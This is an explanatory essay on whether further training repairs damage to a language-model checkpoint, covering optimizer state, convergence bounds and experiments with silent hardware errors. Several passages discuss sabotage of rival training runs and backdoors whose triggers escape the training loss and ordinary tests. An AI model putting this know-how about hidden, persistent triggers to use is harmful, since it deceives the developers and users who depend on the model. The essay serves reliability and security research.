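# Whether continued training heals or compounds damage to a model checkpoint

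## Checkpoints, lost steps and what counts as healing

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI training run from which training can restart after a failure. Large language models train for weeks or months on thousands of processors, and without checkpoints every failure would force the run to start over. But a checkpoint can be damaged if a faulty chip miscalculates before the save, the software writes the file incorrectly, or an intruder alters it. If nobody notices and training resumes from the damaged copy, further training may repair the damage, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

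Engineers need to know which of these to expect, because after a fault they must decide how much work to throw away. The question also matters for sabotage between states. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews a debate about whether great powers would sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, and puts cyberattacks on training runs and data centres at the mild end of a scale that runs up to nuclear strikes. If an attacker deleted a rival's newest checkpoint, the rival would lose the training done since the last surviving backup, and would see and could measure that loss at once. The harm from silent damage is harder to estimate. It may set the rival back less than deletion if training heals it, or much more if it persists and goes unnoticed for a month.

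### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the software draws a batch of text from the training data, runs the model on it and computes the loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the text that actually followed. It then computes the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to move all the weights a little in the direction that should lower the loss, which completes the step.

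The learning rate scales the size of the updates, and engineers usually set its schedule in advance. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) used a typical schedule in their study of hardware faults, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. The learning rate rose for the first 1,000 steps and then declined along a curve laid out over 100,000 steps. In a healthy run, the loss falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a thousand steps late in training reduce it much less than a thousand early ones.

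Saving a checkpoint means copying the state of the run from the processors' memory to more durable storage. *Checkmate* (2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the processors stand idle during the copy. Saving less often reduces this idle time but increases the work lost in a failure, which averages 500 steps when the run saves every 1,000. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming training from there is called a rollback, and the steps that the run must repeat are the lost steps. Operators also roll back when the hardware is sound but the loss has suddenly jumped. According to *COPUS* (2026), engineers training Google's PaLM model saw roughly 20 such spikes and recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the batch that had triggered it.

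### Why the weights alone are not enough

The manual for PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, tells users who want to resume training to save the optimizer's state as well as the weights. It also suggests recording how far training has gone through the data. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) also includes the random-number generators' seeds in a checkpoint.

The optimizer state matters because the common optimizers do not act on the latest gradient alone. AdamW, which Altenbernd and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

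$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Apart from some corrections, the weight then moves by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. The first average smooths out noise from single batches, and the second shrinks the steps of weights with large gradients. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. A wrong value in the second can therefore distort updates long after the fault that caused it.

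A missing history also does harm. Suppose both averages of a weight are reset to zero late in training. The next gradient gives $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.001g^2$, so the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small the gradient is. A weight with settled averages seldom moves by as much as one learning rate, because its recent gradients partly cancel. AdamW corrects for short histories, but this helps only if the optimizer's step counter is also reset. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) traces loss spikes to missing histories in a training method that switches weights off and later switches them back on.

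Training can resume after the optimizer state is lost, but the resulting model may be worse. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, Mitra (2026) repeatedly interrupted the training of a small language model. Restoring the full state gave exactly the result of an uninterrupted run, a perplexity of 24.86 (perplexity is the loss on another scale, and lower is better). Discarding the optimizer state at every pause raised perplexity by about three-quarters of a point when the pauses were short and frequent, and by about a third of a point when they were long. *LLMTailor* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that merging checkpoints by their weights alone makes it impossible to recover training.

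The state also includes the position in the learning-rate schedule, because a run that resumes too far along the schedule takes smaller steps than it should. Mitra tested this on an image classifier by letting the schedule advance while training was paused. Accuracy was a third of a point lower, which is within the variation between his repeated runs, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

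### Four things that can happen to the damage

The table gives invented losses for an undamaged run and for four copies of it, each damaged at step 50,000. We assume that losses normally vary by about 0.002 between healthy runs.

| Step | Undamaged | Healing | Lasting setback | Compounding | Dormant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, just after the damage | 2.600 | 2.750 | 2.680 | 2.610 | 2.600 |
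| 60,000 | 2.545 | 2.552 | 2.570 | 2.565 | 2.546 |
| 80,000 | 2.476 | 2.477 | 2.490 | 2.536 | 2.475 |
| 100,000 | 2.436 | 2.436 | 2.444 | 2.556 | 2.437 |

Healing means that the gap to the undamaged run shrinks until it is within ordinary variation. In the table, the run with the largest jump heals, so the height of the jump is a poor guide to what follows. Healing also takes training steps, and damage late in training may leave too few. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from fine-tuning a language model on defective machines to answer questions. On some machines the loss spiked midway through training and the finished model was sound, but on one it spiked near the end and the finished model answered no test question correctly.

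A run with a lasting setback keeps improving but stays behind by a roughly fixed number of steps. Here the damaged run is 5,000 steps behind, with losses of 2.570, 2.490 and 2.444 that the undamaged run had already reached at steps 55,000, 75,000 and 95,000. The gap in loss still falls from 0.025 to 0.008 because the curve flattens. With noisier runs, an observer could mistake this for healing.

Damage compounds when the gap grows as training continues, even though no new damage occurs. In the table, the compounding run's gap grows from 0.010 to 0.120. The undamaged run had reached the compounding run's final loss before step 60,000, so the compounding run ends more than 40,000 steps behind.

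The last column covers dormant changes. These are implanted alterations that persist through later training and are hard to detect because they do not show up in ordinary loss or test scores. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure of damage is excess loss, which is the damaged run's loss minus the undamaged run's at the same step. It has to be compared with the normal variation between healthy runs. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model from ten random starting points and found a loss of 4.30, give or take 0.006, after 1,000 steps. For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008, and nearly as much when only the order of the data changed. Scores on single benchmarks vary more.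 In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers started from a checkpoint nine-tenths of the way through a run and finished training three times on different data. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, but the score on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, so a one-point drop on a single benchmark is not evidence of damage.

A small difference in loss can represent a lot of training. Step-equivalent loss measures this as the number of steps an undamaged run needs to cover the same difference. When Altenbernd and colleagues repeatedly injected faults over 10,000 steps, their smallest model ended at a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50. Healthy runs had reached the damaged runs' loss some 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. The count can also be negative, because a random disturbance may happen to move the model closer to the goal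 of training. Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018) point this out about a closely related measure in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*. The weakness of the conversion is that it treats a damaged model as a healthy one with less training, when the damaged model may instead have lost one ability and kept the rest. Near the end of a schedule, the loss also falls as the learning rate declines, so the count mixes two effects.

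The distance between the weights of two runs (the square root of the summed squared differences) picks up changes that the loss misses, but it is much less useful for telling whether those changes matter. Ma and colleagues trained identical models side by side on healthy machines and on machines with silent data corruption, meaning hardware that returns wrong results without raising an error. The loss curves nearly coincided while the weights drifted steadily apart. In the question-answering experiments, a model from a defective machine typically disagreed with the healthy machine's model on about 5 percent of the items in one test. That is less than the 6.7 percent of answers that changed when the training data was reshuffled on a healthy machine, and the models from defective machines were no worse. Altenbernd and colleagues likewise found that larger shifts in the weights did not always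 go with higher loss.

A finer question is whether two runs still share a basin, a region of weight space where loss does not rise along the straight line between models. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed one copy and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight very early in training reliably sent the copies into different basins, but the same change later did not. A copy that ends up in a different basin is not necessarily worse. They also found that the distance between two models closely tracks the rise in loss between them in some settings, but not in general.

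Studies disagree on whether models with equal loss have equal ability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models beat smaller ones on downstream tasks at the same loss, and that accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more recent finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even when they differ in size and architecture. A damaged run and its undamaged twin share their training data, so this finding supports using loss to gauge general ability after an accident.

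A normal-looking loss gives no such support if someone has tampered with the model, because loss is an average. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every ten million words of the test text and adds 10 to the loss there. The average rises by 0.000001, which is several thousand times smaller than the variation between healthy runs. A normal-looking loss can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the model. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single machine, describes accidental failures that left a plausible checkpoint or loss after the run had already broken a condition it depended on.

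Particular behaviours therefore need to be tested directly. A tester puts the suspected trigger into many inputs and measures how often the implanted behaviour follows (the attack success rate), or asks a model about knowledge it should no longer have. Such tests can find problems that don't show up in the loss, but they miss anything the tester didn't think to look for, such as an unsuspected trigger.

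### One blow or many, by accident or design

An edit to one checkpoint file damages the run once, and every later step uses correct arithmetic and clean data. A defective chip that stays in the cluster keeps adding damage, as do corrupted documents spread through the training data. Compounding means that the gap from a healthy run grows by itself, so a gap that widens because of new faults does not count. In 1,000-step runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, the damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. A fault at every step left the loss at 7.38, while a fault about once in a thousand steps left it at the healthy 4.30. Qiao and colleagues explain in general terms that training shrinks each disturbance, but if new ones keep arriving, the error cannot fall below a certain level. Rolling back to an earlier clean checkpoint, if one exists, undoes a single edit, but a defective chip will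 go on to damage the repeated steps too.

Damage can also be random or deliberate. Hardware faults are random, but an attacker can look for the change that does the most harm or is hardest to detect. Kwok and colleagues stress that a network's stability depends on the direction of a disturbance as well as its size, and an attacker can choose the direction. Qiao and colleagues' analysis does cover disturbances chosen by an attacker, provided they aren't large enough to send training towards a different solution. Experiments with faulty chips test random damage, so good recovery in them is only weak evidence that a model would recover from a deliberate edit. In one of Delaney's scenarios, a state might merely claim to have planted a backdoor in a rival's training run, and the rival might then hesitate to trust its own models with sensitive work even if they were undamaged.

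## What optimization theory predicts

Optimization theory studies how quickly repeated small corrections bring a set of numbers to the values that minimize a loss. For a well-behaved loss, it predicts that training recovers from a single disturbance in a limited number of extra steps and never makes the damage worse. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this prediction in several ways, and these violations show where healing can be slow or fail.

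### The cost of a single disturbance

Qiao and colleagues define iteration cost as the number of extra steps a disturbed run needs to get as close to the optimum as an undisturbed one. They treat the weights as a point $x$ in a space with one dimension per weight, and the best weights as a point $x^*$. Their main assumption is that each training step reduces the distance to $x^*$ to at most $c$ times its previous value, where $c$ is below 1, wherever a disturbance has put the weights. Plain gradient descent meets this condition if the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

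Suppose the run starts at $x_0$ and a disturbance $\delta_l$ shifts the weights at step $l$. The iteration cost is then at most

$$\frac{\log\left(1+\Delta/\|x_0-x^*\|\right)}{\log(1/c)}, \qquad \Delta=\sum_l c^{-l}\,\|\delta_l\|$$

The proof tracks the distance to the optimum at each step. At worst, a disturbance points directly away from the optimum and adds its whole length to that distance. Each later step multiplies the total by $c$. After $k$ steps the distance is therefore at most $c^k(\|x_0-x^*\|+\Delta)$, as if an undisturbed run had started $\Delta$ farther away. Multiplying the length of a disturbance at step $l$ by $c^{-l}$ gives the extra starting distance that would have had the same effect. The bound is the number of steps needed to remove that extra distance.

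For example, suppose a run starts at a distance of 100 with $c = 0.99$ and has one disturbance of size 5. The table shows how the result depends on when the disturbance occurs.

| Step of the disturbance | Distance just before | Distance just after, at worst | Extra steps, at most | Step at which the healthy run was equally far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6 | 41.6 | 13 | 87 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 70 | 230 |
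| 500 | 0.66 | 5.66 | 214 | 286 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 5.004 | 702 | 298 |

The same disturbance sets the run back further when it comes later, because the run has less distance left to cover. Five units are about a seventh of the remaining distance at step 100, and almost eight times the remaining distance at step 500. As the last column shows, the disturbance cannot set the run back to before step 298, when the healthy run was five units from the optimum, but it can undo nearly all the progress made since then.

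An operator could use such a bound to choose between rolling back and training on. Suppose the last clean checkpoint is 100 steps old, so a rollback loses 100 steps of training. If the damage happens at step 300, training on needs at most 70 extra steps to recover, which is better than a rollback. If it happens at step 500, training on could need up to 214, so a rollback is safer. Qiao and colleagues also analyse partial restoration for failures that destroy only some of the weights. Restoring a random quarter of the weights from an old checkpoint disturbs the run about half as much as restoring all of them.

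The bound does not depend on how close to the optimum the operator wants to get. The run disturbed at step 300 permanently stays up to 70 steps behind. By step 1,000, it is at most 0.009 from the optimum, compared with 0.004 for the healthy run, a difference that would be undetectable in most applications. Under the theorem's assumptions, the damage from a single disturbance cannot compound and heals when measured in loss, although the delay in steps remains.

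These figures all assume a disturbance in the worst direction. If a disturbance of size 5 at step 300 is instead perpendicular to the line towards the optimum, and distances shrink equally fast in all directions, the new distance is 7.0 by Pythagoras' theorem. The delay is then 35 steps, half the worst-case bound. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost every random direction is close to perpendicular to that line, so random faults should cause much shorter delays than the worst case. This advantage nearly disappears late in the run. At step 500 the delay is 203 steps instead of 214, because a disturbance much larger than the remaining distance does about the same harm in any direction.

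Qiao and colleagues tested the bound on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, disturbing its weights halfway through a run of about 100 steps. Random disturbances added far fewer extra training steps than the bound allowed, while disturbances directed away from the optimum came close to it. Resetting a random share of the weights to their starting values also added nearly as many steps as the worst case. Although the choice of weights is random, resetting them undoes progress and so moves the model away from the optimum.

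### Damage that keeps arriving

If a disturbance arrives at every step, the run cannot fully heal. Let $\Delta$ now stand for the largest size of any one disturbance. The distance stops falling when a step removes only as much as the next disturbance adds, that is, when $D = c(D+\Delta)$. Solving for $D$ gives the error floor:

$$D = \frac{c\,\Delta}{1-c}$$

With $c = 0.99$, the floor is 99 times the size of a single disturbance. Disturbances of 0.01 per step, which would be harmless one at a time, can therefore hold the run 0.99 units from the optimum. A healthy run gets closer than that after about 460 steps. The number of extra steps the disturbed run may need rises steeply as the target approaches the floor. A healthy run needs 389 steps to come within 2 units of the optimum, and the disturbed run needs at most 67 more. To come within 1 unit, the healthy run needs 458 steps and the disturbed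 run may need twice as many. No amount of training guarantees that the disturbed run will come within 0.9 units.

Slow convergence raises the floor. If $c$ is 0.999, each step repairs less and the floor is 999 times the size of a disturbance. Independent disturbances in random directions lead to a lower floor because they partly cancel. In the example with $c = 0.99$, they would hold the run at a distance of about 0.07, compared with 0.99 for disturbances that always point the wrong way. A faulty chip that makes the same kind of error each time may fall anywhere between these two cases. Once the operator removes the chip, the earlier theorem applies again and the accumulated damage can fade.

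### Noise, slow convergence and several basins

Language models train by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it, in which the random choice of batches makes each gradient noisy. A standard bound, which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use as the starting point for their account of training, shows what this changes. For a bowl-shaped loss $L$ and a constant learning rate $\eta$,

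$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)-L(\theta_*)] \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2+\eta\sigma^2$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $\theta_*$ are the best weights, $\mu$ measures how sharply the bowl curves and $\sigma^2$ limits the noise. The bound holds from any starting point, so $\theta_0$ can be a damaged checkpoint. The damage then sits entirely in the first term, which shrinks exponentially. If $\eta\mu$ is 0.001, for example, it halves every 693 steps. The second term is the same for damaged and healthy runs. Damage heals, in the sense of disappearing into ordinary variation, once the first term is small compared with the second. Noise also limits how much the timing matters. At a constant learning rate a healthy run stops approaching the optimum when noise takes over, and from then on a given disturbance costs about the same whenever it comes.

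Training has to lower the learning rate to get below the noise, and this slows the repair. Qiao and colleagues analyze the case where the rate falls in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of steps so far. The disturbance then also shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. A disturbance at step 50,000 still has half its size at step 100,000 and a tenth at step 500,000, whereas with $c = 0.99$ it would halve every 69 steps.

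A damaged run can fall further behind in step-equivalent loss even as it recovers. Suppose the disturbance at step 50,000 doubles the distance to the optimum, and ignore the noise. The damaged run is now where the healthy run was at step 25,000, so it is 25,000 steps behind. By step 100,000 it is where the healthy run was at step 50,000. The excess distance has halved, yet the run is now 50,000 steps behind, because it has to cover the same distance with a smaller learning rate than the healthy run had. A growing lag in steps therefore doesn't show that damage compounds unless the gap in loss grows too.

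A more serious difficulty is that the loss of a neural network has many basins. Qiao and colleagues say that their bound can fail if a disturbance pushes the weights into a different basin, because training then moves toward a different solution and the distance to the old one may not shrink. They leave this case to future work. The new basin may be no worse than the old one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

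Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, tested directly whether nearby runs draw together. They trained an 83-weight network to distinguish three species of iris, using all the training data at every step to avoid randomness. They also trained copies whose starting weights differed from the original's by at most a hundred-millionth. At a low learning rate, the loss curves coincided, but the weights tended to drift slowly apart. When the researchers instead disturbed the network after 4,000 steps, the distance between the original and disturbed weights mostly stayed flat or fell slowly, and did not show the steady exponential decline that the theorem assumes.

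At a learning rate a hundred times higher, the distance between the copies at first doubled about every two steps, but the loss still ended close to zero. A larger network with about 50,000 weights, which classified handwritten digits, showed similar early divergence. Both networks are very small by current standards, but they show that tiny differences in the weights can grow exponentially while the network learns its task normally.

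### The falling learning rate

Most large runs lower the learning rate over time, so late damage has less chance to heal. In a bowl-shaped loss, the share of a disturbance that survives to the end of training in a given direction is roughly $e^{-\mu S}$, where $\mu$ is the curvature in that direction and $S$ is the sum of the remaining learning rates. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the run, $S$ is proportional to the square of the steps left. It is down to a quarter of its initial value halfway through the run, and to 1 percent with a tenth of the steps left.

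AdamW can also repair damage through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the gradient. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that this makes AdamW's weights a running average of recent updates. Each step multiplies the old weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting, so the average covers roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. A damaged weight fades at the same rate as the others. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1, this takes about 10,000 steps, and longer as the learning rate falls.

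The next table quantifies both mechanisms for a run of 100,000 steps whose learning rate falls linearly from 0.001 to zero. The figures are for a direction in which the gradient alone would shrink a disturbance by a factor of about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) over the whole run.

| Part of the run left | Summed learning rate left | Disturbance left at the end, gradient alone | Disturbance left at the end, weight decay alone |
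|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 8% | 29% |
| 20% | 4% | 67% | 82% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 95% |

Damage shrinks much faster in directions where the loss curves more sharply. If the curvature is 100 times greater, damage that occurs with a tenth of the run left still shrinks by a factor of 22,000. Since these directions also affect the loss most, the loss should recover quickly at first after late damage and then stay slightly too high.

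Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, also limits how far each weight can move. Kingma and Ba (2014) show in *Adam* that a step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, unless its gradients have been very sparse. Over the last 1,000 steps of the run in the table, the learning rates add up to 0.005. If damage has shifted a weight by 0.05, gradient updates cannot bring it back in that time, even if they all push it in the right direction. Other weights might compensate, but they are under the same limit.

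The effect of late damage depends on how it entered. The size of an edit to the weights in a checkpoint file does not depend on the learning rate, so the most damage remains when the edit is made at the very end. A corrupted gradient passes through the optimizer, which scales the resulting update by the current learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues derive each update's share of the final weights by multiplying its learning rate by the weight decay and the shrinkage from all later steps. For the run in the table, their formula gives the largest share to updates made with about a third of the run left, because earlier updates have had more time to fade and later ones start smaller. The formula is only a rough guide to the effect of a fault because it ignores how each update changes the ones after it.

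The fraction of the run that remains matters more than the number of steps. *Power Lines* (2025) applies the same analysis to different batch sizes and finds that updates from the same part of the training data contribute equally to the final weights if the running average covers the same share of the data. This does not hold for very large batches.

Developers have good reasons to use schedules that leave little room for late repair. Bergsma and colleagues found that a 610-million-parameter model whose learning rate decayed to zero reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 2.5 times as much data with a rate that decayed to a tenth of its peak. Stopping at a tenth would not help much with late damage either, because a linear schedule that ends there has less than 3 percent of its summed learning rate left for the last tenth of the run. An operator who finds the damage late can add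 more steps, but Bergsma and colleagues report that extending a finished schedule gives worse results than planning for the longer run from the start.

### How long Adam remembers a bad gradient

The analysis so far treats a disturbance as a single shift of the weights, but Adam also retains past gradients in two running averages. The first averages the gradients and drives each update, while the second averages their squares and scales the update down. In an average with decay rate $\beta$, a fraction $\beta^k$ of a gradient's contribution remains after $k$ steps. Kingma and Ba recommend decay rates of 0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second, though developers of large language models often use 0.95 for the second.

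| Average and decay rate | Steps until half the contribution remains | Steps until 1% remains | Steps until a gradient 1,000 times too large contributes no more than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient average, 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 44 |
| Squared average, 0.95 | 14 | 90 | 210 |
| Squared average, 0.999 | 693 | 4,600 | 6,900 |

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, observed gradients 1,000 times larger than usual while training small language models on uncorrupted data. They also simulated a single, smaller spike. The average of the gradients took about 50 steps to recover, and the average of the squared gradients had still not recovered when the simulation ended, more than 150 steps after the spike.

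A very large gradient first pushes the weight too far. With decay rates of 0.9 for the gradient average and 0.999 for the squared average, the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate in the first step, just as it does after a reset of both averages. The gradient average then keeps pushing in the same direction, a tenth less at each step. In total, the weight moves by about 32 times the learning rate, with nine-tenths of that movement in the first 22 steps. A checkpoint saved during these steps already contains the remaining bad updates in its optimizer state. With a rate of 0.95 for the squared average, the same gradient moves the weight by a total of only about 6 times the learning rate.

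After a gradient spike, the affected weight changes too slowly. The spike soon fades from the gradient average but stays much longer in the squared-gradient average, whose square root divides every update. If the squared average has a decay rate of 0.999 and the spike is 1,000 times the normal gradient, updates to that weight are at first about 30 times too small. After 2,000 steps they are still about 12 times too small. The loss may look normal throughout, since only the affected weights have slowed down. Lowering the decay rate to 0.95 makes the slowdown worse at first, but it ends within a few hundred steps.

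If the square of the corrupted gradient exceeds the largest number the computer can store, the squared average becomes infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the gradient no longer moves the weight. Further training does not help, because 0.999 times infinity is still infinity. Altenbernd and colleagues saw a single corrupted gradient stop training this way. A checkpoint saved after such an event contains the infinite values, so a run restarted from it will not train until someone resets the optimizer state or restarts from a checkpoint saved before the event.

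They had switched off gradient clipping, a common safeguard, for that experiment. Clipping measures the length of the whole gradient and, if it exceeds a threshold, scales every entry down by the same factor. This keeps the averages finite but does not prevent large spikes in single weights. Altenbernd and colleagues' smallest model had 60 million weights and a threshold of 1, so the clipped gradient of a typical weight was around 0.00013. If one corrupted value dominates the gradient, clipping reduces it to about 1, which is still more than 7,000 times the usual size, and shrinks the other weights' gradients to almost nothing. With clipping on, training continued in their experiments, but the faults still produced repeated jumps in the loss.

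When the gradient's length is infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by zero, so the optimizer receives a gradient of zero for every weight. It makes one update from its stored averages alone, and every processor's work on that batch is lost. A single such event should do little harm. If it happened at every step, the weights would move by the equivalent of about nine more normal updates, and then the run would stop learning. Altenbernd and colleagues leave open whether updates from old averages are more dangerous where the loss is very sensitive to the weights.

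One remedy is to shorten the optimizer's memory by resetting both averages at regular intervals, as Huang and colleagues do. They raise the learning rate gradually over the 150 steps after each reset to avoid the oversized first updates that an empty history would cause. Little theory supports such remedies. Huang and colleagues estimated the harm from spikes using an existing performance guarantee for optimizers similar to Adam, which assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradients that stay below a fixed limit. They found that spikes weaken the guarantee, and they warn that a large spike can exceed the limit and that raising the limit to allow for spikes can make the guarantee meaningless. No result in this literature bounds the extra iterations caused by a corrupted optimizer state, as the iteration-cost theorem does for shifted weights.

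### Changes that do not affect the training loss

Gradient descent repairs a change only if the change affects the loss on the training data. If the weights can move in some direction without altering that loss, the gradient in that direction is zero, so the loss can recover completely while the weights keep part of the change. Such a flat direction corresponds to $c = 1$ in the iteration-cost theorem, which makes $\log(1/c)$ zero and the bound infinite. Danovski and colleagues suspect that flat directions are common and explain why their disturbed networks did not return to the original weights, although one of their tests counted against a simple version of this idea.

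Accidental damage that does not affect the training loss rarely matters, because it usually does not affect anything else either. But an attacker can look for exceptions, such as a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. The loss on every later batch is the same whether or not the backdoor works, so the gradient contains no information about it. Weight decay may weaken the backdoor, and updates made for other reasons may overwrite it by chance, but the theory cannot predict whether they will.

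The theory can establish conditions for the loss to recover. The damage must stop, the weights must stay in a basin as good as the old one, the optimizer's averages must be finite, and enough of the learning-rate schedule must remain. Other damage, such as a backdoor, can still persist when all of these conditions are met.

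## Experiments with computing errors during training

Researchers can test directly whether training repairs damage by comparing a run on faulty processors with an otherwise identical run that has no errors. In most of these experiments, rare errors leave the final loss almost unchanged, while frequent errors cause a clear gap between the two runs and sometimes make training fail. Most of the experiments continued the errors until the end of training, so it is harder to tell whether the gap would close once the errors stopped.

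### How processors produce silent errors

Silent data corruption occurs without a crash or error report, so engineers may not know that a processor is faulty and needs replacing. Large clusters protect stored data with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors in memory. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that these codes do not catch mistakes made during a calculation.

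In large training runs, most silent errors come from processor defects. Some defects date from manufacturing and others develop with wear. A defect may cause errors only at certain temperatures, under heavy load or with particular numbers, so a test can easily miss it. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of training clusters at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reports that defects often appear as hardware ages and that processors which pass general stress tests often fail on specific training data.

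Ma and colleagues cite two public figures on how often silent data corruption occurs during training. Google estimated that it affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors. That is one every nine days, or one for about every 144,000 days of processor time. Meta's figure counts only errors that interrupted the run, so it excludes any that nobody noticed.

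Research on how computing errors affect training began with smaller networks. Altenbernd and colleagues credit a 2023 study by He, Hutton and colleagues with showing that intermittent faults can silently corrupt training and make it converge less well. The study also proposed rolling back whenever a gradient left its expected range. According to Ma and colleagues, He, Hutton and colleagues simulated faults in several kinds of network and worked out when they destabilize training. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), a University of Chicago dissertation, lists the possible outcomes as failure to converge, low accuracy, numerical errors and crashes. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the damage may only become visible later, as a loss spike or a failure to converge, or may stay hidden and make the finished model worse.

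Researchers have used two methods to study how computing errors affect language models. One is fault injection, in which software deliberately changes some of the numbers in a healthy processor's calculations. The other is to train models on machines with real defects.

### The cost of repeated faults

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults while training models of three sizes, built like Meta's Llama models, for 10,000 steps on a single graphics processor (GPU). A fault occurred about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps, so about 3 percent of steps were faulty. The table compares the final losses with those of fault-free runs.

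| Model size | Runs of each kind | Final loss without faults | Final loss with faults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 12 | 3.50 ± 0.002 | 3.61 ± 0.037 | 0.11 |
| 350 million weights | 6 | 3.25 ± 0.001 | 3.37 ± 0.024 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3 | 3.26 ± 0.001 | 3.34 ± 0.005 | 0.08 |

All three gaps are far larger than the variation between healthy runs. The smaller gap for the largest model does not show that large models are more robust, because it comes from three runs that used a different mix of faults and a lower learning rate. The largest model was also still early in training, since after 10,000 steps it had not yet overtaken a model a quarter of its size.

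In further runs, software checked for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeated any step where one occurred. The final losses returned to 3.50, 3.25 and 3.26, and the monitoring slowed training by about 1 percent. The gaps therefore came from a limited number of bad updates large enough to detect. The researchers switched the fault off during each repeated step, which made the repair easier than it would be on a defective processor, where the fault might recur.

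They also varied how often faults occurred and how long they lasted, using the smallest model and runs of 1,000 steps.

| Faults | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| About one step in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| About one step in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| About one step in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |
| One burst at step 500, lasting 1 step | 4.30 ± 0.005 |
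| One burst at step 500, lasting 3 steps | 4.31 ± 0.006 |
| One burst at step 500, lasting 5 steps | 4.32 ± 0.007 |
| One burst at step 500, lasting 7 steps | 4.33 ± 0.008 |
| One burst at step 500, lasting 9 steps | 4.35 ± 0.009 |

About ten scattered faults raised the loss by 0.03 and about a hundred raised it by 0.47, so the damage grew somewhat faster than the number of faults. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that training partly recovers from a fault if it has time before the next one. A single fault had no visible effect, but that does not prove that training fully healed it. If ten faults raised the loss by 0.03, one should raise it by about 0.003, which is only half the normal variation between runs.

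The bursts are this study's best evidence on healing, because about 500 clean steps followed each one. After a burst, the loss rose, then fell and settled slightly above its earlier level. Longer bursts caused larger rises and slower recovery. A burst of nine steps left a gap of 0.05 at the end of the run. The loss in healthy runs fell by 0.42 over the following 1,000 steps, and it fell faster before that, so a gap of 0.05 equals at most about 120 steps of training. The burst therefore set training back by more than the nine faulty steps, though the setback was still modest. The bursts occurred while the learning rate was still rising to its peak, so the results may not hold for later stages.

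A much larger set of experiments found more tolerance for errors. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which simulated a permanent defect from a chosen step until the end. Depending on the run, the defect caused errors at rates from one step in a thousand to every step. When errors occurred in at most one step in a hundred, the final perplexity was statistically indistinguishable from that of healthy runs. Damage appeared when they occurred in one step in twenty or more.

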